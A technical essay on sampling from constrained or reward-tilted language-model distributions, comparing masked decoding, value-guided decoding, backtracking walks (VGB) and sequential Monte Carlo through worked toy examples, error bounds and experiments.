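Masking can also do well when valid text is rare, if w(y) is similar for all valid texts. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* gives the example of three random binary digits that must contain exactly one 1. Masked decoding returns 100 with probability 1/2 and 010 and 001 with probability 1/4 each, but all three should have probability 1/3. Since Z is 3/8, the forward KL could be as high as 0.98 nats. It is only 0.06 because w(y) stays between 1/4 and 1/2.

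*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) warns that masking accumulates a large KL divergence when the allowed tokens have little probability at many steps. But that divergence is measured from the base model, so it includes the unavoidable log(1/Z) as well as the distance from the target.

The measurements partly support the defense. Masking's proxy KL was below 0.1 nats on half of the 14 bit-vector grammars, and on two of them the logistic regression increased it. On general programming benchmarks, AdapTrack's first-try solve rate was at most about five percentage points higher than masking's. But for TensorFlow functions given longer names, AdapTrack raised one model's accuracy from 11% to 51%. Masking does the most damage when the base model's most probable answer is invalid but begins the same way as a valid answer with low probability.

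Users can check for distortion without running any of the corrections. Most masking tools already compute the allowed share at each step, so recording w(y) takes almost no extra computation. The average of w(y) over masked outputs estimates Z at least as accurately as counting valid texts in the same number of base-model draws. The log of that average, minus the average of log w(y), estimates the reverse KL. In the 17-string example, this gives ln(17/32) − (1/2) ln(1/16) ≈ 0.75 nats, the correct value.

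The check can miss severe distortion, as can any estimate made from a sampler's own outputs. In the two-token example with p_b = 0.999, a hundred masked outputs would probably all be BA, which would make the estimated reverse KL zero. Detecting the error requires an independent estimate of Z, which here takes thousands of draws from the base model.

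## How small errors in a value estimate build up along a sequence

Value-guided decoding samples from the target and avoids the distortion of masked decoding when it uses exact values of V*. If its estimates of V* are only a few percent off, the distribution it samples from can still end up far from the target on long sequences. Rohatgi and colleagues built several small tasks to show how this happens.

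### Overrating one letter by 10%

In the simplest task, the base model writes T letters, each of them a, b or c with probability 1/3. A string is valid if it contains no c, so the target gives the same probability to each of the 2^T strings of a's and b's. A prefix of h letters has

V*(prefix) = (2/3)^(T−h) if it contains no c, and 0 otherwise

Suppose our estimate V̂ is correct except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. Value-guided decoding then writes a with probability (1+ε)/(2+ε) and b with probability 1/(2+ε), when both should be 1/2. Each letter adds the same amount to the forward KL:

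½ ln[(2+ε)/(2(1+ε))] + ½ ln[(2+ε)/2] = ½ ln[(2+ε)²/(4(1+ε))]

For small ε this is roughly ε²/8. The table shows the totals at ε = 0.1.

| Length | Forward KL (nats) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.55 |

At length 1,000, the sampler produces 524 a's on average, while the target averages 500 with a standard deviation of 16. Rejection sampling has no such bias, but it needs (3/2)^T draws per valid string, which is about 58 at length 10 and about 4 × 10¹⁷ at length 100.

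Plain masked decoding is exact on this task because V* is the same after a and after b, so all of the error in the table comes from the value estimate.

### Why the errors multiply

Write A(prefix) for the average of V̂ one token later, with the next token drawn from the base model. Multiplying the next-token probabilities of value-guided decoding gives the probability of a whole text:

q(y) = p(y)V̂(y)/A(empty prefix) × the product of V̂(prefix)/A(prefix) over the prefixes of lengths 1 to T−1

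If the value estimates are exact, V̂ = A at every prefix, so the product is 1 and q is the target. In the three-letter task with ε = 0.1, the ratio is 1.1/1.05 ≈ 1.048 after an a and 1/1.05 ≈ 0.952 after a b. The product for a string with many a's therefore includes many factors above 1.

How much the errors build up therefore depends on whether the estimates agree with one another. If V̂ = A everywhere, value-guided decoding samples from p(y)V̂(y), normalized, and only the errors at complete texts affect the result. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation then has a bound that does not grow with length. Estimates defined through the ratio of a fine-tuned model's probabilities to the base model's have this property, but estimates fitted separately to sampled completions generally don't.

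The mismatch between V̂ and A is called the Bellman error. In the worst case, relative mismatches of size ε multiply to (1+ε)^T, which stays below a constant only if ε shrinks like 1/T. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* proves that much larger mismatches can make any sampler need computation exponential in T. It also proves that guiding a single text from left to right cannot reach arbitrary accuracy unless the values are perfect.

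### An estimate that comes one step late

A value estimate can be within a factor of two of the truth and still give no guidance. For example, if the base model is uniform over bits and the tilt is exp(number of 1s), the target makes each bit 1 with probability e/(1+e), about 73%. Suppose the estimate for each prefix is the true value of that prefix without its last bit. This estimate is within a factor of two of the truth, but it is the same whether the last bit is 0 or 1, so it can't guide the choice of that bit.

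This estimate is never off by more than a factor of 1.86, but it is the same whether the next bit is 0 or 1, so value-guided decoding reproduces the base model. The reverse KL is ln((1+e)/2) − ½ ≈ 0.12 nats per bit, which adds up to 12 nats at length 100.

The late estimate shows whether the previous bit was a good choice, but a left-to-right sampler has already committed to that bit and can't use the information.

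### A walk that can delete its last token

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a remedy called VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It walks on a tree of all possible prefixes, with the empty prefix at the root and the complete texts as the leaves.

1. Start at the empty prefix.
2. Give each possible next token v the weight p(v | prefix) × V̂(prefix, v), and give deletion of the last token the weight V̂(prefix). For complete texts, use the true tilt in place of V̂.
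3. Stay put with probability 1/2. Otherwise choose one of the moves in proportion to its weight. The empty prefix has nothing to delete, and a complete text can only lose its last token.
4. After a fixed number of steps, return the text if it is complete. If not, start again.

In the delayed example, the walk adds 0s and 1s equally often. But away from the two ends of the sequence, a move deletes the last bit 65% of the time if it is a 0 and 41% of the time if it is a 1.

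To see why the long-run proportions are right, suppose the link between each prefix and its parent (the same prefix without its last token) has weight p(prefix)V̂(prefix). The rule above then chooses among the links at the current prefix in proportion to their weights. In the long run, such a walk spends time at each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links, because it then crosses every link equally often in both directions. A complete text y has only one link, with weight p(y)τ(y), so the long-run proportions among complete texts exactly match the target, whatever the value estimates for incomplete texts.

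Consider the three-letter task with T = 2 and an estimate that is 50% too high after an a.

| Place | Weight of its links | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prefix | 3/9 + 2/9 | 5/18 |
| a | 3/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 | 5/18 |
| b | 2/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 | 4/18 |
| aa, ab, ba, bb | 1/9 each | 1/18 each |

The overestimate makes the walk spend extra time at the prefix a, but the walk still samples the four complete strings equally often. Value-guided decoding would start 60% of its strings with a, even if it used the true tilt at the last letter.

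VGB generalizes a walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum devised in 1989 to turn approximate counts of solutions into nearly uniform samples of them. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends VGB from left-to-right text to models that fill in blanks in any order, and Jeon and Tao's *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends it to continuous outputs such as images. On problems with a computable target, Jeon and Tao recovered that target despite faulty intermediate values, while the other value-based samplers they tried did not. They warn that a backward step that doesn't reverse the forward one correctly can bias the result. Text avoids this problem because deleting a token exactly undoes adding it.

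### What the guarantees require

The main theorem assumes that the tilt is exact at complete texts and that every other estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. The walk then needs a number of steps proportional to

T² × (1+ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

up to further logarithmic factors. It ends at a complete text with probability at least 1/(8(1+ε)T), and those texts are within total variation δ of the target. Since δ enters only through a logarithm, extra accuracy takes few extra steps. A constant error in the values slows the walk but does not put a floor under its accuracy.

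The T² comes from how slowly the walk leaves a branch of the tree. With exact values, the links at each depth inside a branch have the same total weight as the single link leading out of it. A branch has at most T depths, so the walk escapes at a rate of at least about 1/T, which gives roughly T² steps by the standard theory. Repeating the run until it ends at a complete text raises the total to about T³. Making the walk stay longer at complete texts reduces the total to T² again.

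If the values at complete texts are also estimates, no sampler is guaranteed to reach the target distribution. But if all of these estimates are within a factor of 1 + ε of the true values, the long-run probability of each text is within a factor of (1 + ε)² of its target probability, regardless of the text's length.

Learned estimates are rarely accurate at every prefix, so a second theorem assumes only that V̂/V* and V*/V̂ each average at most 1 + ε over prefixes drawn from the target. Its guarantee is much weaker. The number of steps grows like T⁵, and for all but a share δ of the target's text, VGB generates a text with at least δ/(48T(1+ε)²) times its probability under the target. With T = 32, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, VGB could still generate a text 61,000 times less often than the target would.

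Even this condition is hard to check, because people usually train value estimates on the base model's completions. Training on them limits the error on text the base model tends to write. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case at length T where the average error over the base model's text is only 2^(−T/2), about one in a million at T = 40. Yet one string holds at least half the target's probability, and no algorithm that uses the estimate but not the true tilt can reliably find it.

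### The experiments and what they measured

Rohatgi and colleagues then replaced the hand-made errors with the errors of trained networks. They compared outputs with the full target distribution only in the first of their synthetic experiments.

| Task | Length | Measurement | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three letters | 5 to 10 | KL of the output frequencies | Exact target |
| Parity | 32 to 50 | Time to a valid string | None |
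| Brackets, one prefix | 32 | Valid share, number of distinct valid strings | None |
| Brackets, twelve prefixes | 32 | Positions of opening brackets | Exact samples, one marginal |

The three-letter experiment used a small network for each prefix length, trained on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 completions from the base model. Both samplers used the true tilt at the last letter, so every output was valid and any error was in how often each output appeared. VGB had the lower KL divergence, and the gap grew with sequence length.

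Each KL estimate used 10 × 2^T outputs, so even a perfect sampler would have scored about 0.05 nats. That is more than four times what a 10% overestimate adds at length 10. This floor is the same for both samplers, so it doesn't affect their order, but it makes the worse one look closer to the better one than it is.

The number of steps VGB took grew roughly as the square of the length when training data was plentiful, as the theory predicts, but it could grow considerably faster when data was scarce. One likely reason is that only 1.7% of completions are valid at length 10, so 500 completions include about nine valid ones to learn from.

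### Parity: a late estimate that arises in training

The parity task makes a network learn the delayed kind of estimate by itself. The base model generates blocks of four bits. The first three bits are random, and the fourth is 0 if those three contain an even number of 1s and 1 otherwise. A string is valid if every block ends in 0.

The third bit determines whether a block passes, and the fourth bit shows the result. To value a prefix correctly after the third bit, a network must learn the parity of three bits, which gradient descent learns slowly. After the fourth bit, it only has to read that bit. For part of training, the estimates are therefore accurate only after the fourth bit, when the result is already fixed.

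With such estimates, value-guided decoding fails on half of its blocks and has to restart the sequence each time, so it completes ten blocks in a row only once in 1,024 attempts on average. VGB can undo just the failed block and keep the rest.

Rohatgi and colleagues timed both methods on 8, 9 and 10 blocks of four or five bits, and cut off any attempt after 60 seconds. After the earliest stages of training, VGB took less time and fewer steps and timed out less often, and its advantage grew with both block size and number of blocks. The gain came when the networks had learned the last bit of each block but not yet the bit before it. Neither theorem covers this case, because the estimates are positive for some prefixes with no valid completion.

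This experiment measures only speed, but its target is easy to write down. With eight blocks of four bits, it is uniform over 65,536 strings, so a histogram of about a million outputs would show whether VGB also samples them in the right proportions.

### Brackets and unfamiliar prefixes

The bracket task comes from *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studies how many calls to the base model it takes to find one valid string. The paper assumes a verifier that tells us whether a prefix can still be completed. Suppose the base model writes T uniform random bits and only the all-zero string is valid. On average, rejection sampling takes T × 2^T calls, while checking each token as it is generated takes 2T. At T = 32, those averages are about 137 billion calls and 64 calls. The paper also proves that, for some harder tasks,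 any method without a verifier needs at least 2^(T−1) calls.

Botta and colleagues distinguish finding a valid string from sampling from the target, which is harder. Checking each token and redrawing any that fail gives the same distribution as masked decoding, so it distorts the target in the same way.

The researchers trained a small transformer on balanced strings of 32 brackets. There were two types of bracket, one four times as common as the other. The model was nearly perfect on familiar text but made mistakes after prefixes full of the rarer type. The researchers then took prefixes where the model's next token had been wrong, erased some of the preceding tokens, and let the model continue.

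| Tokens erased | Valid completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 79% |

The problem evidently starts several tokens before the visible mistake. The full method erases a fixed number of tokens whenever a trained verifier rejects the text, up to a set limit, and replaces them with the model's most likely tokens. On 10,000 new prefixes, this reduced the errors from 462 to 200. The replacement step alone prevents the outputs from following the target distribution.

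Rohatgi and colleagues reused this setup, with square brackets at 0.8 and round ones at 0.2. They first fixed a prefix of 16 round brackets and trained value networks on 10,000 completions of it. Here the samplers had no access to the true tilt, so they could return invalid strings. Each sampler produced 3,000 outputs.

| Method | Valid | Distinct valid strings | Steps per output |
|---|---|---|---|
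| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Value-guided decoding | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Highest-valued of 8 candidate tokens | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. VGB is much more accurate than value-guided decoding and at least as varied. Always taking the highest-valued token leads to heavy repetition. But we don't know how many distinct strings a perfect sampler would return.

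The second bracket experiment used twelve unfamiliar prefixes that the base model completed correctly between 1% and 10% of the time, and it applied the true tilt at the end. Rejection sampling provided 10,000 exact samples for a histogram of where the opening brackets fell, ignoring their type. With fully trained values, VGB's histogram was closer to the exact one than value-guided decoding's for all twelve prefixes, with an average error of 0.25 compared with 0.39.

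A stricter test than this single marginal is possible here. A prefix of 16 brackets has at most 439,296 valid completions, which is few enough to list and score with a small transformer. This would give the exact target for every prefix. We could then compute the KL of value-guided decoding exactly, but for VGB we would still need histograms or marginals.

### What backtracking costs

Across the twelve prefixes, VGB took an average of 416 steps per valid string. Rejection sampling took 604, and its samples are exact. Training VGB's values adds 170,000 steps per prefix if each prefix needs 10,000 completions of 17 tokens, so VGB takes fewer steps overall only after about 900 strings from the same prefix. By then the training completions would have supplied between 170 and 620 exact samples. Backtracking should save steps overall where valid text is much rarer, or where one set of values serves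 many prompts.

These step counts are for a faster version of VGB than the one in the theorems. In all the experiments, the walk stopped at the first complete text it reached. The version in the theorems has to run until its position barely depends on where it started. With exact values, it is at a complete text only 1/(2T) of the time, or one step in 34 at T = 17. At T² steps per run, it needs about 10,000 steps to produce each string, ignoring constant factors and without the modification that makes the walk stay longer at complete texts.

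Stopping early brings back some of the bias. In the two-letter example with a 50% overestimate, the first complete string starts with a 6/11 of the time (54.5%), compared with 60% for value-guided decoding and the correct 50%. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut can bias the output but do not determine how large the effect is.

The shortcut is harmless for someone who only wants one good answer. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) analyzes VGB this way, as one of a family of searches that can backtrack and run until they reach a target state. Jeon and Tao prove separate results for how soon their walk first reaches a finished output and how closely its outputs match the target distribution in the long run.

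The bracket experiment suggests that the bias can be substantial. Momentum cut the number of steps on the first prefix by a factor of five, but in the twelve-prefix comparison, VGB with momentum came no closer to the exact histogram than value-guided decoding did. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest there may be a fundamental tradeoff between speed and accuracy. The stopping rule is a simpler explanation. Momentum doesn't change the long-run distribution, so VGB would give the same results with or without it if run long enough. But the walk stops at its first complete text, and with momentum it seldom turns back, so it makes fewer corrections before stopping and does little more than value-guided decoding.

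## How many particles sequential Monte Carlo needs

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) recovers from a bad token by dropping the whole text, whereas VGB deletes only the token. The language model can extend all of SMC's texts, called particles, in parallel, so a run takes T rounds, compared with about T² sequential steps for VGB. But SMC's output distribution approaches the target only as the number of particles grows.

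### Extend, weight, resample

SMC starts with N empty texts. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo (2026)* describes the three operations that it repeats for each token. With value estimates V̂ and the base model writing the tokens, they are:

1. **Extend.** Draw one more token for each particle from the base model.
2. **Weight.** Give each particle the weight V̂(new prefix)/V̂(old prefix). At the last token, use the true tilt in place of V̂(new prefix).
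3. **Resample.** Draw N particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and continue from these copies.

After the last token, SMC returns one particle, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. Zhao and colleagues note that without the resampling step, SMC is ordinary importance sampling on finished texts.

Each estimate V̂ appears in the numerator of one weight and in the denominator of the next. If V̂ is too high for a prefix, the particle gets too much weight at one step and too little at the next, and the error cancels unless resampling has already dropped the competing particles. SMC can even use estimates that come one step late, because it can drop particles after a bad step, whereas value-guided decoding gets no help from late estimates at all.

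### What resampling discards

The rest of the calculations use a coin task. The base model generates each bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every 1 doubles the tilt, so the target's bits are independent and each is 1 with probability 2/3. A 1 multiplies V* by 4/3, and a 0 multiplies it by 2/3.

Suppose four particles start with 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their normalized weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Resampling draws four times with replacement and misses both particles that start with 0 with probability (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. In that case, every particle starts with 1 for the rest of the run, although a third of the target's strings start with 0. On average, 2.6 of the four original particles survive this first round, and later rounds can only reduce that number.

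*Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected number of particles that survive a round of resampling as the sum of 1 − (1 − w)^N over all N particles, where w is each particle's normalized weight. Even with equal weights, only 10.3 of 16 particles survive a round on average, so much of the loss is due to chance. On a set of school mathematics problems, the final texts descended from an average of 5.2 of the 16 starting particles with one masked diffusion model and 1.1 with another.

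The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size 1/Σw², doesn't detect duplicate particles. It ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to N, when all weights are equal. Resampling makes the weights equal, so it resets the effective sample size to N even if most of the particles are now copies.

Many implementations resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as N/2, and carry the weights forward between resampling steps. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler rule that splits only the heaviest particles, thins out the lightest and lets the survivors keep unequal weights. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the ends of some duplicate particles with Metropolis–Hastings moves. These papers measure how many problems the samplers solve rather than how far their outputs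 are from a known target distribution.

Lost variety within a run matters less if we keep only one text per run. In the coin task with ten particles, two final strings from the same run branch apart only about nine bits before the end on average, so long strings are nearly identical. A histogram should use one output from each of many runs. Counting all ten particles as separate draws would make SMC look collapsed even if single outputs across runs closely followed the target distribution.

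### An upper bound on the error

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a guarantee for the distribution of that single output:

total variation ≤ √(T² × C_act × (C_χ² + 1)/N)

T is the number of steps, which is the number of tokens if SMC resamples after each one.

C_act is the largest factor by which one token can raise V*, which is also the largest ratio of the target's next-token probability to the base model's. In the coin task, C_act is 4/3. If a token has probability 0.1 under the target and 0.001 under the base model, C_act is at least 100.

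C_χ² measures the error in V̂. It is the largest value, over all prefix lengths, of the χ²-divergence between the prefixes that the target produces and those that V̂ favors. At each length, this divergence equals the average of V̂/V* times the average of V*/V̂, minus 1, where both averages are over prefixes drawn from the target. C_χ² is zero if V̂ is exact or wrong only by a constant factor at each length.

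In the three-letter task, where V̂ overrates every prefix ending in "a" by 10%, the two averages are 1.05 and 0.9545, so C_χ² is about 0.0023. C_χ² is the same for strings of ten letters or a thousand. The bound depends on how wrong V̂ is at each length separately, so errors in V̂ don't multiply from step to step the way they do in value-guided decoding.

With T = 64, C_act = 2 and a perfect value function, guaranteeing a total variation of 0.1 takes

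N = 64² × 2/0.1² = 819,200 particles

Doubling the length quadruples this number, and so does halving the permitted error. Golowich and colleagues use at most 128 particles in their own language-model experiments. The bound shows which quantities matter, but it is no use for choosing how many particles to run. For the coin task at the same length, it gives about 546,000 particles, but we can calculate that about ten are enough.

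### The error that remains with a perfect value function

Golowich and colleagues show that SMC's output in the coin task is a string of independent bits, like the target, but that each bit is 1 slightly less often than it should be. With two particles, there is a 1/4 probability that both draw a 1. There is a 1/2 probability that only one does, and resampling then selects that particle with probability 2/3. Each bit is therefore 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12, or about 0.583, instead of the target's 0.667.

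The same calculation for more particles gives the exact chance of a 1, and from that the total variation for a whole string.

| Particles | Chance of a 1 | Total variation, 64 bits | Total variation, 1,024 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.627 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 32 | 0.662 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

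The error is about √T/(8N) once it is small. Golowich and colleagues use this task to prove that SMC can need on the order of √T particles even when V̂ = V*. Yet value-guided decoding, which generates a single text, would be exact here. For SMC in general, the number of particles needed lies between the √T of this example and the T² of the upper bound, but nobody has determined where.

The bias arises because SMC normalizes the weights within each round, so a round with two 1s counts as much as a round with two 0s, even though its average weight is higher. The average weights for two 1s, one 1 and no 1s are 4/3, 1 and 2/3. If we count each case in proportion to its average weight, the chance of a 1 becomes 1/4 × 4/3 + 1/2 × 1 × 2/3 = 2/3, which is correct.

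For any task, weighting each run's output by Ẑ, the run's estimate of the normalizing constant, gives the target exactly. Ẑ is the product of the run's average weights. Without this weighting, the outputs are biased for any finite number of particles. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo (2026)* notes that the outputs of plain importance sampling are also biased for any finite number of samples.

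When we know Z, we can check SMC's accuracy using a result from Golowich and colleagues, who prove that its total variation is at most the average of |Ẑ − Z|/(2Z) over runs. Because Ẑ averages to Z, this bound equals the average of max(0, 1 − Ẑ/Z), which a few extreme runs can't dominate. For ten particles and 64 bits, the bound is about 0.33, while the true total variation is 0.10. This is loose, but the general bound gives 23 for the same case, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1.

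The second is a correction that keeps a run's output with probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise starts again. If V̂ is always within a constant factor of V*, this correction makes the error fall exponentially with the number of particles, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to T.

### Rejection at every step

Golowich and colleagues also propose a version of SMC that removes the comparison between particles. It replaces the weighting and resampling at each step with the following loop:

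1. Pick one of the N current particles at random and draw a next token from the base model.
2. Accept the result with probability V̂(new prefix)/(η × V̂(old prefix)), where η is at least as large as that ratio can ever be.
3. Repeat until N new particles have been accepted.

In the coin task with η = 4/3, the loop accepts every 1 and half of the 0s, so each accepted bit is 1 with probability 2/3, regardless of the other particles. With a single particle, the method is the same as value-guided decoding.

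The total variation is now at most the sum of √χ² over all lengths, divided by √N, where χ² is the divergence at each length. With a perfect value function, this bound is zero for any number of particles. For the three-letter task at length 100 with the 10% overestimate, it guarantees an error of at most 0.1 with about 2,200 particles, while the bound for ordinary SMC requires 1.5 million.

This requires extra proposals, about η for every particle at every step. That adds little computation when η is 4/3. In ordinary text, however, a single token can multiply the value many times, and η must be large enough to cover the largest such increase.

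### Why a fixed number of particles is never enough

Both versions are myopic in Golowich and colleagues' sense, meaning that they choose the particles at each length without using V̂ for any longer prefix. The paper proves that no myopic method can work at every length with a fixed number of particles, even if V̂ is always within a factor of e³ (about 20) of V*. The number must grow at least as fast as log T/(4 log log T).

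The proof uses a target that slightly favors a hidden string of bits, and value estimates V̂ that reveal those bits late. A method with one particle fails if V̂ reveals each bit one step after the method has chosen it. The proof extends this to N particles by dividing the string into blocks. V̂ reveals a block's first bit only at the end of the block, and the middle of the block is a task on which N − 1 particles already fail. If all the particles have the same first bit, that bit is only a guess. If their first bits differ, at most N − 1 particles share each value, which is too few to solve the middle task.

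This result matters mainly in principle, because the formula gives only 1.3 particles at a million tokens. It does show that sequential Monte Carlo can't avoid the growth with length without some form of lookahead or backtracking, which VGB uses.

### A bound based on consistency

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, which appeared a month earlier, gives a different condition. For a total variation of δ, it is enough to have

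N ≥ L⁶ × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T−1))/(2δ)

Here L is the largest factor by which V̂ can rise or fall in one step, and ε is the largest Bellman error, which is the relative mismatch between V̂ at a prefix and the average of V̂ one token later.

With perfect values, ε is zero and the bound grows only in proportion to T and 1/δ. In the coin task L is 1.5, so for 64 bits and δ = 0.1 the bound is about 3,600 particles, which is far fewer than 546,000 but still far more than ten.

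However, the bound grows with the sixth power of L. If some token can cut the value to a tenth, L is at least 10 and the bound requires more than 300 million particles. If a token can make the constraint impossible to meet, L is infinite and the bound doesn't apply. Golowich and colleagues' bound depends only on how far a token can raise the value, so dead ends don't affect it.

The bounds also differ in their sensitivity to errors in V̂. The 10% overestimate in the three-letter task produces a Bellman error of ε = 0.05. At length T = 100, this makes the factor (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) alone about 4 × 10¹², while the same overestimate raises Golowich and colleagues' requirement by 0.2%.

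The earlier paper's exponential lower bound for constant Bellman errors is compatible with Golowich and colleagues' polynomial bound because the two results are about different errors. Even when V̂ is roughly consistent from one token to the next, small mismatches can compound until V̂ is exponentially far from V*, which makes C_χ² enormous. In the three-letter task, the mismatches offset one another, and V̂ stays within 10% of V*.

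### Switching prompts: an exact target on real text

To test these predictions on a language model, Golowich and colleagues used a task where they could know V* without listing, recursion or rejection sampling.

Take one language model and two prompts. The base model is the language model under prompt A, say a request for a short scene about a dragon. The target is the same language model under prompt B, which might ask for the scene as a news article. Write M(y | A) for the probability of text y under prompt A. The tilt is the ratio

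τ(y) = M(y | B)/M(y | A)

Multiplying the base probability M(y | A) by this tilt gives M(y | B), which already sums to one, so Z = 1. The value function is the same ratio for a prefix:

V*(prefix) = M(prefix | B)/M(prefix | A)

This holds because the tilt, averaged over completions that the model writes under prompt A, equals the prefix's ratio times the sum of the completions' probabilities under prompt B, and that sum is 1.

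A designer can therefore draw each exact sample with a single generation from the model under prompt B, and can compute V* and the target probability of any text by scoring it under both prompts. Previously, only small synthetic tasks offered all of this. However, the method only works for targets the model can already write from left to right. Requiring a rare word, or a correct solution to a hard problem, creates a target whose next-token probabilities are hard to compute, and such targets may be harder to sample from in ways this task doesn't show.

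### Building a misleading value function

The task also lets the experimenter decide how wrong V̂ should be. Golowich and colleagues add a third prompt, C, and set the estimate for a prefix of h tokens to

V̂(prefix) = V*(prefix) × [M(prefix | C)/M(prefix | B)]^(α(1 − h/T))

With α = 1, the exponent is close to 1 for the first tokens, so V̂ is close to the correct value function for reaching prompt C instead of prompt B. The exponent shrinks as the text grows and reaches zero at the end, where V̂ equals the true tilt. V̂ therefore steers SMC in the wrong direction early on, and SMC has to recover as V̂ becomes more accurate.

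The main test uses α = 2, which makes the exponent exactly 1 halfway through the text. At that point, V̂ is therefore the exact value function for the wrong prompt. The choice of prompt C controls how harmful that is.

### What predicted the sampling error

The experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with 32 particles except where the number of particles was itself the subject.

The first experiment varied the accuracy of V̂. Prompts A and B were identical, so V* was 1 everywhere and sampling directly from the model would have been exact. Any error beyond the bias of SMC therefore came from inaccuracies in V̂. The 50 versions of prompt C asked for the same story in different styles, and each text had 64 tokens. The χ²-divergence was too noisy to estimate, so the experiment used the forward KL from the target's distribution over 32-token prefixes to the one favored by V̂. Across the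 50 cases, this KL had a correlation of 0.81 with SMC's error. Results were similar with other sets of prompts and with α = 1.

The second experiment used an exact V̂ and varied the distance between base and target, with 50 target prompts and 32 tokens. C_act was infeasible to compute because it depends on the single most extreme token across all possible texts. The proxy was the per-token KL from target to base, which averages the log of the ratio whose maximum defines C_act. SMC's error again rose clearly with this quantity.

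The two quantities in the bound predict where SMC does worse, at least on this task, though accuracy on the paper's mathematics benchmarks followed a different pattern. They don't predict how much worse it does. Golowich and colleagues report χ²-divergences far larger than the number of particles, so the bound gives no useful guarantee, yet SMC still benefited from V̂.

A third experiment varied the number of particles from 2 to 128 over 50 sets of prompts, with α = 1. SMC's average error fell as particles were added, and it was lower than either alternative's for the same running time.

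Neither alternative is a strong baseline on this measure. The paper defines its "sequential importance sampling" baseline as value-guided decoding one token at a time, so more computation brings it closer to the distribution defined by the misleading V̂, not to the target. Increasing n pushes best-of-n toward texts that are extreme for prompt B rather than typical. Drawing whole texts from the base model and picking one with probability proportional to its tilt would have been a useful third baseline, because it converges to the target.

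### What the error measure can miss

All these results depend on the log-probability discrepancy, which is a sum of absolute differences. Each difference is between the average log-probability of the token at one position in the sampler's outputs and the average at the same position in exact samples. The sum covers every position in the text, with the model under prompt A and again under prompt B.

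We can compute the measure from outputs alone, so it works for SMC, whose output probabilities we can't compute. Golowich and colleagues chose it partly because 32 particles are too few to get close to the target in total variation, so using total variation would leave little to compare.

But the measure compares only averages, so it could overlook the loss of variety that resampling is known to cause. Suppose the model writes fair coin flips under both prompts. Every token then has log-probability log ½, so a sampler that always returns a string of 1s gets a perfect score of zero, although its total variation distance from the target is almost 1. With real text, a sampler that keeps returning one story can score well if that story's tokens are about as probable as usual.

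The measure also has a noise floor, because an absolute difference between noisy averages is positive even for a perfect sampler. Golowich and colleagues count it in the measure's favor that it was positive in all their experiments, but noise alone would make it positive. If token log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 2 nats, one output from each of 200 runs gives a floor of about 0.11 nats per term. The first two experiments each add up 64 different terms, so a perfect sampler would score about 7 nats. Scoring a fresh batch of exact samples in the same way would show how much of each reported error is noise.

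The task also allows stricter measures. One evaluation of the model under prompt B gives the target's exact first-token distribution. Comparing this with a histogram of SMC's first tokens, corrected for noise, would give a lower bound on the total variation distance between SMC's output and the target. Because Z is known to be 1, the average of max(0, 1 − Ẑ) over runs gives an upper bound on the same distance without extra computation.

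## How trained samplers collapse onto a few outputs

SMC can lose variety within a run, but the next run starts fresh. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so variety lost in training is also missing from later runs. Reinforcement learning from a program that marks answers right or wrong often causes this loss. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the trained model is right more often on its first attempt, but the chance that at least one of many attempts is right often falls.

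Researchers disagree about why trained samplers collapse. The target distribution may be narrow, the model may be unable to represent it, or the optimizer may fail to reach it. If we can list every output with its target probability, we can measure how much each cause contributes.

### A task with 27 sequences

Dymetman used sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first token equals its last, which leaves nine valid sequences out of 27. The base model's probabilities for each token depend on all the earlier tokens and are random but fairly even. It produces valid sequences about 35% of the time.

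The sampler in training (the policy) is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one, so the third token can't depend directly on the first. Dymetman trained it by gradient ascent on the KL-penalized objective J for 8,000 steps, starting from the base model. He computed each gradient by summing over all 27 sequences, so the gradients had no sampling noise.

| 1/β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
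|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many others |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

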